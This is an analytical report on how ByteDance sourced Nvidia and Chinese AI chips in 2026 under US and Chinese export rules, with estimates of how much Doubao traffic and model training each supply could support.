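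The two governments' rules left ByteDance almost nowhere to put the rest. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in other countries. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Beijing's import limits apply to the mainland, so Hong Kong was one of the few places where both governments' rules allowed the chips. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November waiting for Beijing's permission, and several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

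The reported figure of 600,000 may be too high. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold US$2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. That would pay for about 120,000 H200s, a fifth of the reported stock. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or still owned some of them.

Kress also said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H20 and H200. The January rule is still in force, so Nvidia could apply for licences again. In early December, however, the stock in Hong Kong was the only lawful source from which ByteDance might get more Hopper chips.

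### How much of Doubao's traffic the chips could carry

The table uses the analyst 熊's formula for Doubao's chip needs to estimate roughly how much demand these numbers of chips could meet. It covers a large model that uses 110 billion parameters per token and a small one that uses 20 billion. 熊 made the estimate for the H800, but the H200 has about the same arithmetic speed.

| H200s | Tokens a day, large model (trillions) | Tokens a day, small model (trillions) | Share of Doubao's June volume |
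|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (probable deliveries) | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0.6–4% |
| 100,000 (reported US allowance) | 12 | 64 | 6–36% |
| 700,000 (reported 2026 budget) | 82 | 449 | 45–249% |

The chips delivered could have handled only a few per cent of Doubao's traffic. The full allowance might have covered the 60 trillion tokens a day that Doubao was adding each quarter, but only if ByteDance ran the small model and used none of the chips for training. If ByteDance had spent its whole planned Nvidia budget, it could have run all of Doubao on a small model with hundreds of thousands of chips left over.

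These estimates are uncertain because the formula counts only arithmetic. Reading the KV cache would slow the chips down, while cached input would reduce the computation needed. Even so, 10,000 chips would be too few under any plausible correction.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary widely. Reuters reported in June that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said the share had "effectively fallen to zero". According to the same article, Chinese companies had nearly 41% of the market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, which leaves about 59% for Nvidia and other foreign suppliers. The research firm Bernstein forecast a 2026 share of about 8% for Nvidia and more than 50% for Huawei, according to 虎嗅网's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026).

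Much of the difference comes from the dates. Nvidia could sell the H20 for part of 2025, so its share that year would necessarily be higher. Huang's remark predates the first H200 approvals in August, while a forecast for the whole of 2026 can include chips that arrived later. The US$2.4 billion in autumn sales alone would be 8% of a US$30 billion market. Huang was also lobbying Washington to relax the controls, so he had a reason to make the loss sound complete.

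The figures may also measure different things. One covers servers and the other AI semiconductors, and a share of units can differ greatly from a share of revenue. If a company buys one H200 and twelve of Iluvatar's inference chips at the average price of 12,000 yuan each, Nvidia gets about half of the money but supplies only 8% of the chips.

These figures are all shares of new sales, but chips from earlier years, such as ByteDance's H20s and L20s, keep working. A large part of Doubao could therefore have been running on Nvidia hardware in June 2026 even if Huang was right about sales. The market shares probably also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

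### Computing abroad

In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a company founded in Singapore. The hardware would cost more than US$2.5 billion, support AI research outside China and serve customers worldwide, according to 虎嗅网. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H200, so these chips would match roughly 82,000 H200s, eight times the number ByteDance seems to have received in mainland China.

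Aolani had probably not finished the project by September. *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz that month, announced another 22,000 GPUs for Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, which would bring Aolani's total to over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 from earlier projects, fewer than the 36,000 in the plan, and Aolani also has other customers. The press release doesn't mention ByteDance.

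According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), ByteDance also rents more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from the British company Nscale, through a Singapore subsidiary, Spring. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. In Brazil, the developer Omnia is building a large data centre for ByteDance near the port of Pecém. It should start operating partially early in the third quarter of 2027, too late to help meet demand in 2026.

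Computing capacity abroad is well suited to training, because the chips in a training run need to be close to each other but not to the users. It can also serve ByteDance's foreign customers, but serving Doubao's users in China from abroad is harder.

Distance is the smallest obstacle. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The Malaysian state of Johor, where ByteDance has rented data-centre space for years, is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip. From Pecém, in Brazil, it takes at least 150. A text answer that takes ten seconds to generate is delayed only once, and few users would notice. An agent that runs its tools in China could be delayed at each step, which adds at least 7.5 seconds to a 50-step task if the model runs in Brazil. Users would also notice the delay in a voice conversation.

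China's data rules are a more serious problem. Since March 2024, a company has generally had to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before sending the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a year. Doubao has 200 million daily users, whose conversations and photos contain a lot of personal information. ByteDance could more easily move work abroad if it doesn't involve personal data, such as preparing training material, but that would free only some of its chips in China.

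US export rules have become an obstacle too. Until November 2026, they generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply the chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. Spring could therefore rent B200s in Norway, but Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell them to it.

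A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to renting. The bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. Fewer than 600 B200s are enough to exceed that limit. ByteDance can't avoid it by dividing its work among several connected sites, because the rule counts their combined TPP.

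The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, regardless of who will use them, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. It therefore affects both Aolani's Malaysian sites and the Brazilian data centre. Another exception covers commercial recommendation systems such as those that online shops and social media use, according to 아이뉴스24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). That exception could help with TikTok's video recommendations, but not with a chatbot such as Doubao.

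| Source of Nvidia chips | Rules in early December 2026 | Practical result |
|---|---|---|
| H20s and H200s for mainland China | US licence after case-by-case review, plus Beijing's approval | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| B200s for mainland China | US presumption of denial | Almost no chance of a lawful sale |
| Purchases by ByteDance's foreign subsidiaries | US presumption of denial | Almost no chance of a lawful sale |
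| Large-scale rental abroad | US licence | Existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one |

It is unclear how strictly the US government will apply the new rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security normally drafts such rules, but according to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took that as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Commerce Department will now decide on the licences. Other Chinese developers already report damage. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent,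 Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

### Scarcity, policy and the wish for more suppliers

ByteDance's behaviour suggests that it turned to domestic chips because it couldn't get enough from Nvidia. It planned to spend US$14 billion on Nvidia chips while their export to China was still uncertain, took H200s when Beijing allowed it, and rented B200s on two continents. According to AsiaOne, it began moving part of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers only after the November rule. But the most advanced Nvidia chips are especially valuable for training, so ByteDance might still have been content with cheaper domestic chips for inference.

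Evidence also suggests that ByteDance would have bought Chinese chips anyway. Huawei and Cambricon were already major suppliers before the Iluvatar talks, and Beijing was promoting local chips to make the country more self-reliant. Having several suppliers also gives a buyer more bargaining power and some protection if one fails to deliver. Google and Amazon design their own chips even though they can buy Nvidia's without export restrictions. In China, Alibaba's chip unit had delivered 470,000 GPUs by March 2026, and Tencent accounted for about 84% of the chipmaker Enflame's revenue in 2025, according to 虎嗅网.

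The timing of ByteDance's orders doesn't show whether it chose Huawei freely. In April 2026, media reports said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had paid deposits to reserve Huawei's next generation of AI chips. The US government was by then willing to license H200s, but Beijing had not yet approved any imports, so ByteDance couldn't count on receiving any.

In the second half of 2026, Nvidia chips were scarce for ByteDance largely because of Beijing's policy. The H200s in Hong Kong had already cleared the American controls, but Beijing's import limits kept them out of mainland data centres. US rules prevented ByteDance from having B200s on the mainland and meant it could no longer count on renting them abroad. Without the American restrictions, Beijing might have pushed domestic chips less hard, though it also had its own industrial reasons for promoting them.

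Wanting several suppliers is a weaker explanation for the Iluvatar talks in particular. ByteDance already had two large domestic suppliers, and a third that had mainly served government projects would add little bargaining power. The talks would make more sense if Huawei and Cambricon couldn't deliver enough chips. Chinese chip production still can't keep up with demand, according to AsiaOne's sources, and the November rule worsens the shortage by limiting what Chinese designers can order from TSMC and Samsung.

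## Which chips does ByteDance use for training and which for inference?

ByteDance probably trains its flagship Doubao models mainly on Nvidia chips and uses Chinese chips mostly for inference. But in December 2026 the company disclosed that it had pre-trained a smaller family of models, Seed-OSS, on Chinese chips. It also plans to spend more on its own AI chips in 2027, although the first chip it designed performed worse than it had hoped.

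### The division that Yicai reported

In Yicai's June report on the Iluvatar talks, Lv and Chen wrote that ByteDance had separated its supply of training and inference chips. According to them, among ByteDance's Chinese suppliers, Huawei provides Ascend chips mainly for training in large clusters and as the foundation for pre-training, Cambricon's chips meet some mid-range and high-end inference needs, and Iluvatar's Zhikai chips handle inference for heavy online traffic.

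It is unclear how much of this describes ByteDance's own data centres. Lv and Chen cite industry sources for the talks but give no source for the sentence about the three suppliers, which could just summarise how the companies position their products. Iluvatar's part was at most a few months old when the article appeared, and may have been only a plan. The list also omits Nvidia, even though ByteDance's published experiments on serving models used Nvidia chips throughout.

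A strict division would also remove much of the benefit of having several suppliers, because a buyer gains little bargaining power or security unless one supplier's chips can replace another's. If Huawei's Ascend were ByteDance's only Chinese training chip and Cambricon's its only high-end inference chip, neither Huawei nor Cambricon would have much competition.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei's Ascend chips are widely used for inference, whether or not ByteDance uses them that way. Huawei has published tests of how fast the Ascend 910 can serve DeepSeek's models. 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese edition, reported that DeepSeek's new attention code for the newer Ascend 950 performs up to 425 trillion operations a second in the prefill stage of inference, or 98.5% of a peak of about 431 trillion. According to figures in ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer paper, an Nvidia H800 can perform about 989 trillion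 16-bit operations a second and an H20 about 148 trillion. If the Ascend figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 950 is less than half as fast as an H800 and nearly three times as fast as an H20.

The same article cites a report by the broker Citic Securities on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash running on the 950DT version of the chip. Key parts of both prefill and decode used more than 98% of the available arithmetic capacity. That is surprisingly high for decode, so the figure probably describes individual operations and not the whole service. Citic added that the chip still performs worse than advanced foreign hardware.

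Memory is one of the constraints. The Chinese developer MiniMax adapted its M4 model to the Ascend 950DT and Alibaba's Zhenwu M890, and had to work around the limited arithmetic and memory capacity of such chips. It cut the KV cache for each token to a quarter of the previous model's and moved most of the cache to solid-state drives. The company says these changes made prefill 4.48 times as fast and decode eight times as fast. ByteDance could use similar methods for Doubao, but it would have to change the model as well as the software that serves it.

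Cambricon's role is harder to test because Lv and Chen don't name the chips ByteDance uses or say what counts as "mid-to-high-end" inference. The phrase could refer to large models, to customers who pay for fast answers, or to more expensive chips.

The size of ByteDance's orders is also unclear. 虎嗅网's summary of the April reports about deposits for Huawei's new chips gives no quantity or price. But Huawei and Cambricon together probably receive far more of ByteDance's money than Iluvatar does. At the average price of 12,000 yuan, 50,000 Iluvatar chips would cost 600 million yuan, or 0.7% of the 85 billion yuan set aside for AI processors in ByteDance's preliminary 2026 budget. In May, ByteDance gave domestic chips a larger share of its budget, which Feng attributes to a desire to reduce geopolitical risk and follow Beijing's wishes. Both reasons apply equally to training and inference chips.

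Production limits what either supplier can deliver. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding its output, according to a 2 December Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Reuters reported in November that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. TSMC was generally steering them towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are too old for a competitive AI chip.

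ByteDance must also compete with other large buyers. On 20 November, China Mobile opened a tender for AI systems containing 52,160 chips, about 2.5 times as many as in its first round, according to 第一财经. The tender is roughly the size of the reported Iluvatar order. China Telecom had already sought 5,248 AI servers at a maximum price of 25.8 billion yuan. 虎嗅网 notes that after chips leave the factory, getting thousands of them to work together reliably takes further engineering. This delays training more than inference.

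### Where does ByteDance train its flagship models?

ByteDance doesn't disclose which chips it uses to train the flagship Doubao models, but the indirect evidence suggests it uses Nvidia's. LatePost's account of the chip shortage implies that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips for training and Chinese chips for inference, a simpler division than in Yicai's account.

ByteDance's efforts to rent B200s abroad fit this division. AsiaOne describes such capacity as a crucial workaround for Chinese companies that wanted to train advanced models. ByteDance would have had less reason to seek chips abroad if its Ascend clusters had been good and large enough.

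The best evidence from ByteDance itself is a speech by Zhu Wenjia, a senior manager at its research team Seed, at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026. Zhu said that domestic chips "may" provide crucial support for large-scale training in the future, according to the full text in 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026). That would be an odd thing to say if Ascend chips were already the foundation of Doubao's pre-training, as Lv and Chen's description suggests.

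Later accounts dropped the "may" from Zhu's remark. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) summarised Zhu as saying that domestic chips will provide that support, and the headline in 第一财经 was similarly definite. Zhu had reason to be cautious. The speech described ByteDance as well behind the leading American laboratories and short of resources, and called for much higher computing efficiency to compensate.

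ByteDance also wants Nvidia chips for work other than training. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that as of October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at an average price of less than US$12,000 each. Nvidia's RTX PRO cards use cheaper and slower memory than the H200, so the three companies probably wanted them mostly for inference and video.

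Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, or about 150,000 to 300,000 cards. If ByteDance received a third of the lower number, it would get 50,000 cards, as many as it is discussing with Iluvatar. The orders suggest that ByteDance uses Chinese chips for inference partly because Nvidia can't supply enough suitable ones, and that it would readily run more of Doubao on Nvidia hardware.

### Seed-OSS and pre-training on Chinese chips

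Zhu also disclosed in the speech that ByteDance had pre-trained the Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. ByteDance published the models on 20 August 2025, according to the model card, ByteDance Seed's *Seed OSS 36B Base woSyn* (2025), so the pre-training ended more than fifteen months before the speech. Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*, dated 7 December, nevertheless presents the pre-training almost as a new achievement.

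ByteDance trained the 36-billion-parameter Seed-OSS on 12 trillion tokens, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025). Zhu didn't say who made the chips or how many ByteDance used. Huawei is the most likely supplier because Lv and Chen associate its chips with training, but that is a guess based on one sentence.

The model's size gives a rough idea of the hardware needed. Pre-training took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming that the model uses all its parameters for every token and that each parameter takes 6 operations per token. On chips with a peak speed of 200 trillion operations a second, running at 45% of that peak, the job would take about 333,000 chip-days, or nearly three months on 4,000 chips. The estimate assumes a lower percentage than the 55% Zhu gave for MegaScale, the training system ByteDance built in 2023. ByteDance also released a version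 trained without synthetic data (text written by other models), so it may have repeated some or all of the work.

Such a run is far too large for a laboratory demonstration, so at least one Chinese chip could do serious pre-training by mid-2025.

The run is still small compared with what ByteDance wants to do next. Zhu said that Seed's next base model would have more parameters than its predecessors, and TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) puts the planned size at 5 trillion. The table compares Seed-OSS with a hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model that trains on 50 trillion tokens and uses 110 billion parameters per token, which is the analyst 熊's guess for Doubao.

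| | Seed-OSS | Hypothetical 5-trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 36 billion | 110 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Operations | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips needed to finish in 83 days | 4,000 | 51,000 |
| Memory for weights and Adam's records | 0.5 TB | 70 TB |
| Chips needed to hold one copy (128 GB each) | 4 | 547 |

The last two rows assume 16 bits per weight and six times as much memory for the records that the Adam training method keeps. Four chips in one server can hold all of this for Seed-OSS, so most of the communication that can't be delayed stays inside the server. The larger model would need at least 547 chips to hold one copy, and those chips would have to exchange data constantly, within every layer or between layers. Success with Seed-OSS is therefore weak evidence that the same chips could train a flagship,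 although Zhu expects the experience to help with larger runs on the next generation of Chinese chips.

Other evidence on training is more limited. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's parameters instead of a small subset, which showed that the chips could handle a very large model. But DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model, and pre-training usually takes much more computation than post-training, which refines the model afterward.

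ByteDance pre-trained Seed-OSS on Chinese chips, without announcing it, ten months before Feng (2026) reported the DeepSeek work in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Feng described a common view that Chinese chips work well for inference but are hard to use for training, which is much more complex. Seed-OSS shows that they can nevertheless be used to pre-train a useful model. Everything known about ByteDance is still consistent with the weaker claim that companies prefer Nvidia chips for their largest training runs.

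### Inference as part of training

Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because modern training includes a great deal of inference. Zhu said that leading American laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. A company may have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones. Zhu attributed the 200 trillion figure to industry speculation, and the other numbers are also estimates.

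Generating 1,000 trillion tokens to train a model is still ordinary inference. That is about five and a half days of Doubao's June traffic by token count, but it takes more computation because Doubao's total includes input tokens, many of them probably cached. Huawei measured 1,943 tokens a second for each Ascend 910 chip in decode. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need about four months.

Slow chips running large batches could work well for generating synthetic data, because no user is waiting for it. ByteDance could also generate it at night and at weekends, when fewer people use Doubao. Reinforcement learning needs inference too, because the model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score for each attempt. Chips bought for inference can therefore support training, so a reported purchase of them isn't necessarily a response to user traffic.

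### ByteDance's own chips

ByteDance has been designing an AI chip since 2019. TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), summarising a November report by LatePost, describes an accelerator modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Units, which Google uses for both training and inference. ByteDance wanted better performance and lower power consumption for its own AI work. In 2026 the chip reached tape-out, the last stage of design before manufacturing, but it performed below expectations. The team is now developing a successor.

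Shi Yunfeng, who leads that team and another that designs data processing units (chips that manage network and storage traffic), has resigned and is handing over the work. LatePost's report doesn't appear to give a reason, so the resignation may be unrelated to the chip's performance. The change of leadership could still delay the chip's successor.

It is unclear whether this accelerator is the AI chip that ByteDance reportedly talked to Samsung about manufacturing. If the November rule keeps ByteDance from using Samsung or TSMC, the company will have to compete with other Chinese designers for SMIC's limited output.

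ByteDance and the American company Qualcomm are developing a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software in every server. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, reports that ByteDance aims to finish the design by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year, citing three people familiar with the project. ByteDance has used an early version since late 2025. Qualcomm's role is to speed up development and help secure manufacturing capacity.

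Agents increase the need for both CPUs and AI chips, though CPUs can't replace AI chips in running Doubao. Between calls to the model, an agent may use CPUs to search files, run a program or query a database. If the CPUs are too slow or too few, tasks take longer and the AI chips may have to keep the KV caches of paused tasks in memory. Chen links the CPU project to agents and rising internal demand from Doubao and Seedance.

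In October, ByteDance was also in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for smartphone chips. TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the deal could make ByteDance MediaTek's second-largest customer for such chips, after Google. The deal was not final, and its volume was undisclosed. The talks predate the November rule, which could make it harder to manufacture an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

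| Chip | Type | Intended work | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's TPU-like accelerator | AI chip | ByteDance's AI workloads; training or inference unspecified | Taped out in 2026; successor in development |
| MediaTek's custom chip | AI chip | Data-centre AI; training or inference unspecified | Advanced talks in October 2026 |
| CPU with Qualcomm's help | General-purpose processor | Ordinary software, including the tools that agents use | New version due for mass production in late 2027 |

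Inference would be the natural first use for either AI chip. ByteDance runs the same few models on a huge scale, so it can design a chip for those models alone. An unproven chip that fails also does less damage in inference than in training.

### The shift in the 2027 budget

In a 2 December Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, four people familiar with the matter said that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, because the November rule threatened their access to Nvidia hardware overseas. The three companies had not decided how much to move and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. None of them responded to requests for comment.

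According to the report, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware elsewhere. If it lost all access to Nvidia, most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers. Huawei would probably remain its largest domestic supplier, and Enflame might also receive more. Alibaba planned to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head.

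Two of the sources said that ByteDance planned to spend more on its own AI chips while continuing to buy from its long-standing suppliers, Huawei and Cambricon. It is unclear from this whether purchases from those two suppliers would also increase or stay the same.

It seems odd for ByteDance to spend more on its own chips after the first one disappointed and the head of the programme resigned. ByteDance may have confidence in the successor chip, or the sources may have counted chips that MediaTek would make to ByteDance's specifications. The higher spending could also be mostly for development. If the successor chip takes as long as the CPU to go from final design to mass production, ByteDance would have to finish designing it in early 2027 to get large numbers that year.

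The full report mentions neither Iluvatar nor Kunlunxin. This fits the anonymous denials about Kunlunxin in June, but it is only weak evidence against an Iluvatar deal, since the sources were discussing long-standing suppliers and money ByteDance had intended for Nvidia. If the 2027 Nvidia budget was similar to the roughly 100 billion yuan planned for 2026, moving a tenth of it would free 10 billion yuan, almost 17 times the price of 50,000 Iluvatar chips. A source describing where that much money would go could easily leave out a small supplier.

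The shift could also lead the companies to use more Chinese chips for training. They would have to move some of the training they did overseas to domestic chips, or use domestic chips for other work so that Nvidia chips in China could do that training. Executives and analysts told Reuters that relying on domestic chips could slow the development of new models. The shortage of Chinese chips may also make the money hard to spend. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow.

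## What could the Iluvatar and Baidu chips add?

Fifty thousand Iluvatar chips would probably handle only a few per cent of Doubao's June traffic, though the share could be larger if they mostly served agents. They would cost ByteDance about 600 million yuan, less than its net profit for one day. Fifty thousand is almost as many chips as Iluvatar had delivered in total by mid-2025. It is harder to estimate what Baidu's Kunlunxin chips could add, because Reuters' sources gave no quantity or price.

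### What Iluvatar's chips can do

In its half-year results, Iluvatar CoreX describes its Zhikai inference series only in general terms. The series has "enhanced integer computing units", which suit models that store their weights as 8-bit integers, and "optimized data channels". The next generation will support more low-precision number formats, so the current one probably supports few of them.

Iluvatar shipped 9,500 Zhikai chips and 6,200 of its Tiangai training chips in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU-Maker Iluvatar CoreX Seeks $475 Million in Hong Kong Listing* (2025). Dividing each series' revenue by its shipments gives an average price of about 9,200 yuan for a Zhikai and 30,600 yuan for a Tiangai. At less than a third of the price, the Zhikai probably has less memory, slower memory or both. The Tiangai's specifications are therefore a reasonable upper limit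 for the Zhikai chips of that period, though the advanced version that Iluvatar sold in 2026 may be better.

The table compares two Tiangai cards with three Nvidia chips. The Tiangai 100 figures are the manufacturer's claims, as listed in EvoKernel's *天数智芯 天垓 100*, and the A100 figures come from EvoKernel's *NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80GB*. The second Tiangai appears in *算力卡推理评测*, a test sheet from Ruijie, a network equipment maker. The sheet calls the card "XX150", but its driver files use the name BI150, which apparently belongs to the Tiangai line.

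| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiangai 100 | 32 | 1,200 | 95 | 300 |
| BI150 | 64 | – | 192 | 350 |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 | 2,039 | 312 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3,000 | about 1,000 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | – | 4,096 | 148 | – |

The H100 row is for the faster of the two versions on NVIDIA's data sheet. The sheet gives 2,000 trillion operations per second, but that applies only when the chip can skip half of the work because many weights are zero. The H20 figures follow from ByteDance's MegaScale-Infer paper.

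The H20 has about one and a half times the arithmetic speed of the Tiangai 100 but 3.4 times the memory bandwidth. The gap is widest in decode because that stage depends most on memory bandwidth. The BI150 has two dies that each perform 96 trillion operations per second, so it is roughly equivalent to two Tiangai 100s on one card and uses only a little more power than one.

A Tiangai 100 could still run a small model well. The 20 GB model from the earlier examples would leave 12 GB for KV caches, enough for 30 requests of 4,000 tokens each. To generate one token for every request, the chip would read all 32 GB, which takes about 27 milliseconds. It would therefore produce about 1,100 tokens a second, or 37 per request. Real speeds would be lower, because this calculation counts only the time spent reading memory.

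Large models would be much harder to run. A 200 GB mixture-of-experts model needs at least seven such cards just to hold its weights. Tiangai 100s exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection for cards in a server, at 64 GB a second, while EvoKernel lists 600 GB a second for the A100's own links. If the Zhikai has similar limits, it suits the smaller versions of Doubao far better than the flagship.

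Iluvatar released a fourth-generation Tiangai in July 2026. The company says it optimised this chip for running prefill and decode on separate chips, and for separating attention from the rest of the model. ByteDance's researchers had published both techniques, so the chip is a more interesting product for ByteDance than the older cards. But it came out after the June reports, so it was probably not what the two companies were discussing.

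### How large is Iluvatar?

Iluvatar shipped 7,800 chips in 2022, 12,700 in 2023 and 16,800 in 2024, according to KrASIA's *Iluvatar CoreX becomes first Chinese GPGPU firm to gain HKEX listing approval*. By the end of June 2025 it had delivered more than 52,000 to over 290 customers, an average of about 180 each. Sales then accelerated. IDC counted 45,000 for all of 2025, which implies that Iluvatar shipped nearly 30,000 in the second half.

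Iluvatar CoreX still earned most of its 2025 revenue from training chips. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue of 1,033.6 million yuan, including 583.7 million from the Tiangai training line and 338.9 million from the Zhikai. By then it had more than 340 customers and over 1,000 projects. Its small average order is consistent with its focus on government procurement.

In the first half of 2026, the proportions reversed. The Zhikai brought in 654.2 million yuan and the Tiangai 261.9 million, out of a total of 945.7 million. Zhikai revenue was about 2.6 times as high as in the second half of 2025.

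Huatai Securities forecast that Iluvatar would have revenue of 3.04 billion yuan in 2026 and ship more than 100,000 chips, 139% more than in 2025, according to Reuters. First-half revenue was 31% of the forecast for the year, the same share as in the first half of 2025, so Iluvatar was on course if the same pattern held. An order of 50,000 Zhikai chips would make up almost half of the forecast shipments but only about a fifth of the forecast revenue.

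Iluvatar remains small even among Chinese chip designers. In the same six months, Cambricon had revenue of 5,996 million yuan and Moore Threads 1,736 million, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Cambricon made a net profit of 2,311 million yuan.

Iluvatar made a profit of 106 million yuan, but without its investment gains it would have lost about 654 million. Lee's *700 million yuan paper profit underpins turnaround*, published before the full results, estimated that loss at 590 to 730 million and concluded that the chip business was still far from profitable. Research and development cost 559 million yuan in the half-year, more than the 402 million of gross profit from chips.

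### Did the chips reach ByteDance?

Iluvatar doesn't name its customers, but its accounts contain several hints that it gained a large one in the first half of 2026. The 2025 annual report listed financial services, retail, healthcare and transportation as the industries using the Zhikai series. The 2026 half-year results listed the internet industry first. An internet company may have tested the Zhikai in 2025, but the industry apparently became an important market for the series only in 2026.

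The amount customers owed Iluvatar also rose by 661 million yuan in six months, to 1,238 million, which is more than its revenue for the period. A big shipment on credit shortly before the end of June could explain the increase, and a buyer like ByteDance could easily demand credit. Slow payment by many government customers could also explain it.

Contract liabilities, which are mostly customers' advance payments for undelivered goods, fell from 127 million to 54 million yuan over the same six months. ByteDance therefore can't have paid a large deposit for later deliveries, although it may have ordered without one.

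Iluvatar's accounts show an unusual loss on server components, which cost it about 186 million yuan and sold for only 14.8 million. Iluvatar said it had "long-term strategic relationships" with the buyers and accepted the loss to support future business. A discount on components would not reduce the margin on the Zhikai chip, so it could explain how ByteDance got the favourable price that Liu reported even though that margin rose. If all the components went to Zhikai buyers, the combined gross margin on chips and components would be about 9%, not 36%.

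No direct evidence shows that ByteDance was one of those buyers. Iluvatar booked the component sales in Hong Kong and all its chip sales on the mainland, which could mean that different companies bought them. In August, Lee still treated the ByteDance deal as only a possibility. But Iluvatar's accounts make a first delivery before July plausible, and they fit Liu's report of a completed purchase better than they fit talks that had only just begun.

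### Kunlunxin

One advantage Kunlunxin has over Iluvatar is that another internet giant already uses its chips. Reuters' source named Tencent as a customer, and ServerNews' *ByteDance ведёт переговоры о покупке китайских ИИ-ускорителей Iluvatar CoreX и Baidu* (2026) specifies Tencent Cloud. A cloud company has to run many customers' models reliably on the same hardware, so if Tencent uses the chips in large numbers, ByteDance would take a smaller technical risk with Kunlunxin than with a supplier to government projects.

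The commercial risk is larger. Baidu competes with ByteDance in chatbots and in selling access to models. To get good performance from the chips, ByteDance would have to tell Kunlunxin's engineers a lot about how Doubao works, and its orders would reveal how fast it expected to grow. But Tencent also competes with Baidu and bought the chips anyway, so the risk doesn't rule out a purchase.

ByteDance would also have to share Kunlunxin's output with Baidu. Lv and Chen reported that Baidu was building clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs across China. They didn't specify which chips, but Baidu has good reason to use its own where it can. Kunlunxin would have to delay any ByteDance order or divert chips from Baidu's clusters to fill it.

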